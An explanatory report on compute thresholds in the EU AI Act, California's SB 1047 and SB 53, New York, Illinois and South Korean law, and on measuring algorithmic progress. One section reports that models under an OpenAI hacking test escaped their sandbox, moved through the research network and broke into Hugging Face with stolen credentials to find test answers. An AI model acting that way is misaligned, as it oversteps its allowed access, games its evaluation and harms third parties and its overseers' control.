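Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the guidelines, such a company counts as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of text takes more compute. With a fixed compute threshold, a small change to a large model could count as a new model, while a thorough retraining of a small one might not.

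For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 10^25 FLOP, so a company that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it would become the provider of the modified model. Because the original was classified as posing systemic risk, the law would presume that the modified model also poses it. The company would have to notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models, although its documentation, copyright policy and data summary would need to cover only the modification.

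If the company doesn't know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

| Compute used to modify a 3 × 10^25 model | Original compute known or estimated | Original compute unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 5 × 10^24 | Not a provider | Provider |
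| 1.2 × 10^25 | Provider | Provider |

A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore create legal duties for its customers. For ordinary general-purpose models, the substitute limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A small company could afford to reach that limit, which would cost about $42,000 at $1.80 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its top speed.

When the original compute is known, few modifications come close to the limit. If another company had turned DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1, it would have used roughly 7 × 10^23 operations, about a fifth of V3's total, so it would not have become a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines describe the rule as mainly forward-looking.

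The rule also leaves a gap just below the upper threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold for systemic risk. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it is not a provider, and the first company did not make the modification. Neither would have to notify the Commission. This can happen whenever the original model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The Commission could still intervene, because the one-third rule is only an indication, but it would first have to learn of the modification some other way.

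### How lawmakers chose 10^25, and how many models exceed it

EU lawmakers set the threshold at 10^25 operations to separate the leading models of 2023 from the rest. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, was above it. This explanation is based on the state of the market, not on any ability that appears at that level of compute. Like the treaty drafters, the lawmakers had no way to calculate how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

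The number of models above the threshold soon grew. In a count that probably dates from mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Some of these are uncertain because Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores when a developer reveals too little. The current number is almost certainly higher. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, an April 2026 article for the regulatory news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

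Cheaper computation is one reason. At the H100 price and utilisation used above, 10^25 operations cost about $12.5 million, which a company well behind the leaders can afford.

### The complaint that the threshold catches too many models

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Their complaint has some merit because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, so a presumption that covers dozens of ordinary models would be wrong too often.

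Defenders of the current threshold can reply that the presumption is rebuttable. A model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and the European Commission expects that standard to rise as capabilities increase. The provider of a new model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations should therefore find it easier each year to show that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category. In principle, the category could continue to track the leading models without any change to the threshold.

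Rebuttal is a poor substitute for revising the threshold. The Act describes it as meant for exceptional cases, and each provider has to prepare its own evidence and comply with every duty while it waits for a decision. Providers must also present their arguments when they notify the Commission, so if a model is among the best at that point but ordinary two years later, its provider has no clear way to end those duties. The guidelines describe later reassessments only for models that the Commission has designated. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, was among the experts who, by Bertuzzi's account, supported both a new threshold and a rebuttal mechanism. Since the Act already has such a mechanism, they presumably wanted an easier one.

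Other critics think the threshold misses dangerous models. *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), a LexisNexis legal news summary, lists more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as developments that undermine the threshold. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects to using any single quantity. The Act originally regulated AI systems by their use, whatever the technology, and CERRE regards the compute thresholds as a significant departure from that approach.

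Both groups can be right, because a single compute threshold can include weak models trained with a lot of compute and miss strong ones trained with little. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the weak models but also more of the strong ones, which the Commission would then have to identify and designate individually.

### Who can change the number

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without reopening the whole law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block such an act, normally within three months. Blocking one in the Council takes a qualified majority, so no single country has a veto. In MIRI's draft, the United States or China alone could prevent any lasting change. The EU can use a more flexible procedure because its members have already given the Commission this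 power by treaty, whereas a new agreement between rival states would have no similar arrangement to build on.

Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to supervise only the leaders. Treaty drafters such as Miotti expect their thresholds to fall, but the EU threshold is meant to follow the most advanced models, so most of the pressure has been to raise it.

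A tenfold increase would match the threshold in the American laws, but it might not limit the number of covered models for long. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to the number it found above 10^25 in the earlier count, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These projections extrapolate past growth in training compute, so they would be too high if developers found ways to build leading models with less.

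The Commission has discussed a revision for more than a year. In July 2025, according to Bertuzzi, it planned to brief member states in September and preferred to keep the revision separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules. Its science service, the Joint Research Centre, had by then set up a pool of experts to advise on which models belong in which category. In its guidelines from the same month, the Commission accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability and promised to keep looking for other criteria that smaller companies could easily apply. It also mentioned benchmarks as a possible future test of whether a model is general-purpose.

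An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported. That order is unfortunate if the review leads to a higher threshold, because the Commission would then rely more on those criteria to identify capable models below it. By April, experts and national governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

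Lawmakers also left the threshold unchanged when they amended the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and requires the EU to give the office adequate resources.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could ask providers to comply but could not punish them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If dozens of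 providers disputed their classification at once, the unit would struggle to test their claims.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative before August. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn of models that providers had failed to report.

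*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the Union and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern model behaviour rather than training compute. There seems to have been no public dispute over whether a particular model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published the number of notifications it has received.

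An open letter to EU leaders that month pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories, who included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including those about compute. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. The EU is pursuing a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report.

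## The 10^26 line in American and South Korean law

The United States has no national law like the EU's AI Act, but it had a compute threshold in force before the EU did. President Biden set it at 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. The order lasted less than fifteen months, but California, New York and South Korea have since put the same number into their own laws.

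### The 2023 executive order

Companies developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their measures to protect the model's parameters from theft, and the model's safety test results. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. The order counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not avoid the reporting requirement by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

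For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Such models are much smaller than language models, and officials feared that the models could help someone design a pathogen. A run of that size costs about $125,000 at the H100 price and utilisation used for the other laws and drafts, so many organisations besides the big AI companies could afford one. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

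The order also set a speed threshold for equipment. Anyone who acquired a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and total capacity, even if they never trained a large model on it. The rule applied only to machines in one data centre that were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching the threshold takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, and at 40% utilisation such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in 29 days. But the order did not specify a number format, and at 8-bit precision about 50,000 H100s would reach the threshold.

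Like the EU's lawmakers, Biden's officials seem to have chosen their main threshold by looking at existing models. It excluded every model known at the time, including GPT-4, and applied only to the next generation. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to cross it was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025.

By then President Trump had revoked the order, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Its thresholds were meant to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule by the time Trump revoked the order. After Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, the Trump administration briefly considered a mandatory government review of the most capable models. The resulting executive order in June set up only a voluntary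 scheme, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

### California's first bill and the cost test

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, while the federal order was still in force. The bill kept the 10^26 threshold but covered a model only if its training compute would also have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. It also applied to developers who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

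From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have replaced both compute thresholds by regulation. If it had not, the original definition would have stayed in force, according to the copy of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

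In 2024 the cost test made almost no difference, because a run of 10^26 operations cost about $125 million, but it would have mattered more each year. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same run falls below $100 million after about eight months. A developer could use 1.6 × 10^26 operations before reaching the cost limit after two years, and 3.2 × 10^26 after four. The effective threshold would therefore have risen without any decision by the agency. A rising threshold suits a law aimed at the biggest spenders much better than one aimed at dangerous abilities, because algorithmic progress would have made the models below the line more capable at the same time.

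SB 1047 would have required the developers it covered to be able to shut a model down completely, to commission a yearly outside audit, and to refrain from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have imposed duties on cloud companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, citing mainly its scope. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

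### SB 53

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by state senator Scott Wiener with the same threshold. Newsom's objection about small models applies equally to this law, but it places a lighter burden on developers. It mostly requires them to publish what they do about catastrophic risk and lets them choose their own precautions. Heim and Koessler had recommended pairing a crude measure with light duties in this way.

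California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text, which defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of companies that control it or that it controls.

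| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new frontier model | Every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers |
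| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers |

A California Assembly committee added the money test only in July 2025, setting it at $100 million to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. By September, legislators had raised it to $500 million in response to opponents' concerns, according to a later California Assembly analysis. They had also dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030, removed all models below the compute threshold from the bill, and deleted a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the bill's scope by regulation.

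No Californian agency has the European Commission's power to change the threshold itself, so only the legislature can change it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but legislators can ignore the recommendations. In making them, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this.

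### How SB 53 counts operations

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Heim and Koessler once advised leaving such post-training out. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one. The law doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models, so a company that distils a very large model into a small one apparently counts only the small one's training.

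California's law also leaves a gap when two companies train the same model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases the parameters, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result appears to be a frontier model. However, the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has personally used enough computing power to cross the line, and neither company has. On this reading, the law covers the model but makes neither company responsible for it. The EU's one-third rule leaves a similar but smaller gap, whereas in California the two companies could split this work equally and neither would be a frontier developer.

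The same wording protects small firms. A start-up that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning another company's model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, does not become a frontier developer.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. That version set the threshold at 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, much like SB 1047. Unusually, it also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distilled model's own computing cost exceeded $5 million.

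That rule avoids the main difficulty with Aguirre's. The developer of a student model only has to find out whether the teacher was a frontier model and how much the student cost, not how many operations went into the teacher. The $5 million minimum also exempts hobbyists and most universities. But at the prices used here, $5 million pays for about 4 × 10^24 operations, more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3, so a developer could distil a strong model without reaching the minimum.

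Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, says that California's law inspired both the New York and Illinois frameworks. Illinois differs mainly in requiring developers to have outside evaluators assess their models, which California and New York had both considered and dropped. CSIS traces the high compute thresholds common in state bills to Biden's order and notes that legislators often add a test of cost or revenue.

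The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But the case for a transparency law depends on whether it covers the developers who have something to disclose, and that depends more on the law's definitions than on the duties it imposes.

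### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a level set by decree. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of these systems, set up a system for monitoring and responding to accidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

South Korea's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. A system must also meet conditions on how advanced its technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. In the EU, by contrast, crossing the compute threshold is normally enough to trigger the duties.

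When the act took effect, the ministry said that no model, Korean or foreign, met the conditions, so the safety article applied to no one. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 threshold. Either the ministry did not accept outside estimates for models whose developers keep their compute secret, or the other conditions excluded those models. Even if a model does meet the conditions, the penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

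### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an incident in California gave SB 53 its first serious test. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data sets, announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems with a malicious data set and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Days later OpenAI said its own models had done it.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the incident, based on OpenAI's account. The company was testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages.

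The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out. They then moved from machine to machine through OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. There they reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test they were taking, and broke in using stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test.

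KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The first reason is mostly right. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, the theft of a model's parameters and the loss of control over a model, count only if someone is hurt or killed. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law's list of dangerous conduct includes autonomous cyberattacks, so the break-in was the right type of event, but it did far too little damage to qualify.

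The last kind requires no injury. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Only this kind has an exclusion for evaluations, and the exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests because it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, and nobody had asked the models to deceive OpenAI or leave the sandbox, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

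A regulator who wanted a report would still have had to show that exploiting a software flaw is a "deceptive technique" and that the escape revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. The second point seems easier to show. OpenAI had a reasonable case that it did not have to report the incident to the state, but not because the incident happened during a test. The company told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

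There may be a third reason. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The duty to report covers only incidents involving a frontier model. If the models that broke into Hugging Face were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the law only encouraged OpenAI to report the incident, however much harm they caused.

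AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the models were above the threshold. Lowering the threshold alone would not have created a clear duty to report the break-in, because the break-in still would not have clearly met the definition of harm. Widening the definition alone would have created one only if the models were above the threshold. California would have to change both to be sure of hearing about the next case.

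Even a mandatory report would have stayed confidential, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The public gets only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in January 2027.

### California's review of November 2026

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. The next month, Newsom ordered state agencies to write recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors working inside AI companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

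The resulting review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, among them Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI and legal institutions. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the official announcement, groups the recommendations under three headings:

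- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies, and the companies should undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for shutting a model down, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

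The second recommendation addresses SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. None of the three would change the compute threshold, but the first could make it less important, since standards for "all AI companies" would, taken literally, apply to developers far below 10^26. Even a university spin-off with a 10^22 model would need independent testing at every stage, so a workable law would have to bring back some kind of lower limit.

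California's AB 1, introduced on 7 December, would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of two new Californian bills. The bill would also place evaluators inside the companies and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, endorses the bill and says it carries out the review's recommendations and in places goes further. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on those recommendations, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

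### Anthropic's proposal and the objection from David Sacks

Anthropic had suggested the same figure, 10^25 operations, six months earlier, in June 2026. It proposed that laws cover developers who train a model with more than that amount of compute and also have either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. In 2025 it had backed SB 53 while calling 10^26 a starting point. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, so more of its models would fall between 10^25 and 10^26, but he has no access to competitors' figures.

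David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the lower threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal safety law. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objection that the rule could impose costs on smaller developers and so give richer laboratories an advantage. He adds that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations he associates with leading models.

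Anthropic's proposal adds two financial tests to the compute threshold, and a start-up that spent its whole budget on one 10^25 run would fall far below both. Sacks would have a strong case against a threshold of 10^25 alone, because a start-up can afford such a run after one good funding round and dozens of models already exceed that threshold.

| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Money test |
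|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological models) | None |
| SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million |
| RAISE, as amended | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, with other conditions | None |
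| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 | AI revenue of $500 million or research spending of $1 billion |

The money test also keeps protecting small developers as computation gets cheaper, which a fixed compute threshold can't do by itself. Biden's order used one compute threshold both to identify powerful models and to exempt small companies, so the threshold had to be high. When a separate test protects small companies, legislators can set the compute threshold based only on which models deserve attention.

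SB 53 applies its revenue test only to the heavier duties. If California changed only the law's compute threshold, from 10^26 to 10^25, every developer above the new threshold would have to publish model reports and report incidents, whatever its revenue. These duties are light, and a developer can meet the first with the documentation that most already publish alongside a new model. Still, they would apply to the small developers Sacks has in mind. Applying a financial test to every duty, as Anthropic proposes, would exempt those developers.

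The two tests also count different kinds of money. SB 53 counts all revenue, so a car maker that trained a large model for its own use would be a large frontier developer because of its car sales. Anthropic's test counts only AI revenue, and would leave the car maker out unless its research budget reached $1 billion. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell avoids SB 53's heavier duties but would meet Anthropic's test through its research spending. Counting research spending is the more important change, because a laboratory like that may well be close to the frontier. California's SB 27, another bill of December 2026, also combines a model above 10^25 with $1 billion of spending on frontier AI research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*).

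As for Sacks's claim about competition, a law with such a test would impose costs only on the richest laboratories, which if anything would help their smaller rivals. A start-up would face the duties only after passing $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending, when it could afford a compliance team. Customers might pay slightly more for the covered companies' models, but that would also favour the smaller companies.

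The money test does not address the other half of the objection, that 10^25 is too far below the frontier. A rich company would still have to follow the rules for every model it trained above 10^25 operations, including small, cheap ones far less capable than its best. How serious this is depends on where the frontier is. Sacks puts it at 10^27, but Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some of those were among the most capable available. The 10^25 threshold may therefore be less than ten times below the compute used to train some of the best models, even if it is a hundred times below the largest runs.

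A more worrying problem, which Sacks doesn't raise, is that a company's money reflects its ability to bear a burden but has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A firm with thirty employees could distil a leading model into a strong hacking tool for a few million dollars and stay under both the compute threshold and the money test. In SB 53's preamble, the California legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further laws. Newsom had made much the same point in his veto of SB 1047. Raising the money test or adding new ones can only widen that gap.

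Companies could also try to avoid the revenue test through their corporate structure. SB 53 adds up the revenue of firms under common control, so a large technology company can't escape the test by moving its training to a subsidiary. This rule doesn't cover a laboratory that a large company finances but doesn't control, and several AI companies have raised money this way. A test of research spending would help here too, because it counts the laboratory's own spending wherever the money came from.

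### Bills in Congress

Federal lawmakers could replace these state definitions or leave them in place. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which defined an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The federal proposals of late 2026 differ most in how they would treat state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum and add recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, as Hashim and colleagues report. Under such a minimum, California could keep a compute threshold lower than the federal one. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would instead override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*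 (2026). If Congress passed it as drafted, much of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 could lose its force, regardless of the compute threshold each used.

A federal definition would affect California even if it did not override the state's law. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommended definitions with any adopted in federal law, as far as the state law's purposes allow. If Congress adopted 10^26, the department would have to justify recommending 10^25 for California. California's legislature could use the federal definition as a model for revising its own if Congress chose 10^25 or a test of capabilities.

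## The 2026 Claude models trained below 10^26 operations

McCandlish disclosed in a post on X on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below the threshold in American and South Korean law. He added that some had taken considerably fewer. According to IT之家, he also said that outsiders generally overestimate the computation behind Claude, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

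McCandlish conceded that publishing even this much would help competitors. The statement makes Anthropic's engineers look good, but it also supports a lower threshold that would cover more of Anthropic's own models. The company therefore had no obvious reason to understate its totals.

### What the statement leaves out

McCandlish did not give a total for any model or say which models were below 10^26 operations. He also didn't explain how Anthropic counts operations, though *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that he later confirmed that the totals include post-training.

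Whether a rule counts the compute used to train teacher models could make the biggest difference. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public evidence, suggests in a reply to backslashN that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, SB 53 would apparently count only the compute used to train Opus, while Aguirre's rule would add all the compute that went into Mythos, which could put Opus above 10^26 operations.

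"Most" also implies that some models used 10^26 operations or more. Nesov guesses that Mythos and Fable did, and probably Opus 5.5, but that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 did not. If he is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above the threshold is enough. But it would not have to publish a frontier model report or report incidents for most of the models it released in 2026, because those duties apply only to frontier models.

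The disclosure also affects Aguirre's plan, which exempts developers from strict liability for a system that uses no more than a tenth of each of his two caps. For total operations, that limit is 10^26. Aguirre meant the exemption for modest systems, but some of the best models of 2026 would meet the limit on total operations, provided that they were not distilled from a large model.

### Outside estimates near 10^27

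Outsiders had put the leading models much higher. An estimate in *my picture of the present in ai* gives about 10^27 operations for both Mythos and Spud, OpenAI's code name for a model from the spring of 2026. It starts from electricity. Each company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity in late 2025, and 300 megawatts would power about 200,000 H100s. Their combined top speed at 8-bit precision is about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Three months at 40% utilisation then gives

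4 × 10^20 × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

The arithmetic is right, but it shows only what a company could have done with that many chips, not how many it used, for how long or in which number format. At 16 bits the same chips would perform half as many operations per second but would still reach 10^26 in about two weeks. If Anthropic had anything like this capacity, it could have trained every Claude model above the threshold and chose to use the chips for something else.

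McCandlish's statement contradicts some estimates for smaller models, but not the estimate for Mythos, which may be one of the exceptions. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic on about 50,000 H100s. He now thinks Anthropic used half as many chips and 16-bit arithmetic, which would reduce the total to about 7.5 × 10^25. An inspector who relied on the hardware method could make the same fourfold error.

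Anthropic had earlier said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though future models would be much bigger, according to Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI. At the H100 price used throughout this report, $30 million pays for about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet used roughly that many, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 used at most about four times as many.

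### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress lets a developer reach a given capability with fewer operations. The usual source for a rate of threefold a year is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 published test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law that included the year as well as the size of the model and its data. The fit separates the improvement that came from larger training runs from the improvement that came with time. Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months means a gain of

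2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times a year

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for governments, gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study.

This long-run average doesn't show which innovations produced the gains. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual innovations and found that most contributed little. At the training scale of 2023, switching from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer accounted for 72% of the total gain (measured on a logarithmic scale). Most of the rest came from correcting the balance between model size and data. Both gains grow with the size of the run. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over ten years, but for tiny runs of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the improvement in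 hardware over the same period.

This dependence on scale makes the yearly rate hard to interpret. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 at 10^25. A company that adopted the design once and then kept building larger models would seem to improve its algorithms every year, even if it invented nothing further. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that the eight-month figure is mostly an artefact of this effect. Its author, who disclaims any expertise in the subject, estimates that true improvements to the learning method since 2018, excluding the transformer and the corrected balance, total less than tenfold.

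Better data may have mattered more than better training recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were largely independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or a factor of 1.9 a year. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may help large models less than small ones. They also think the newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured at 10^19 operations.

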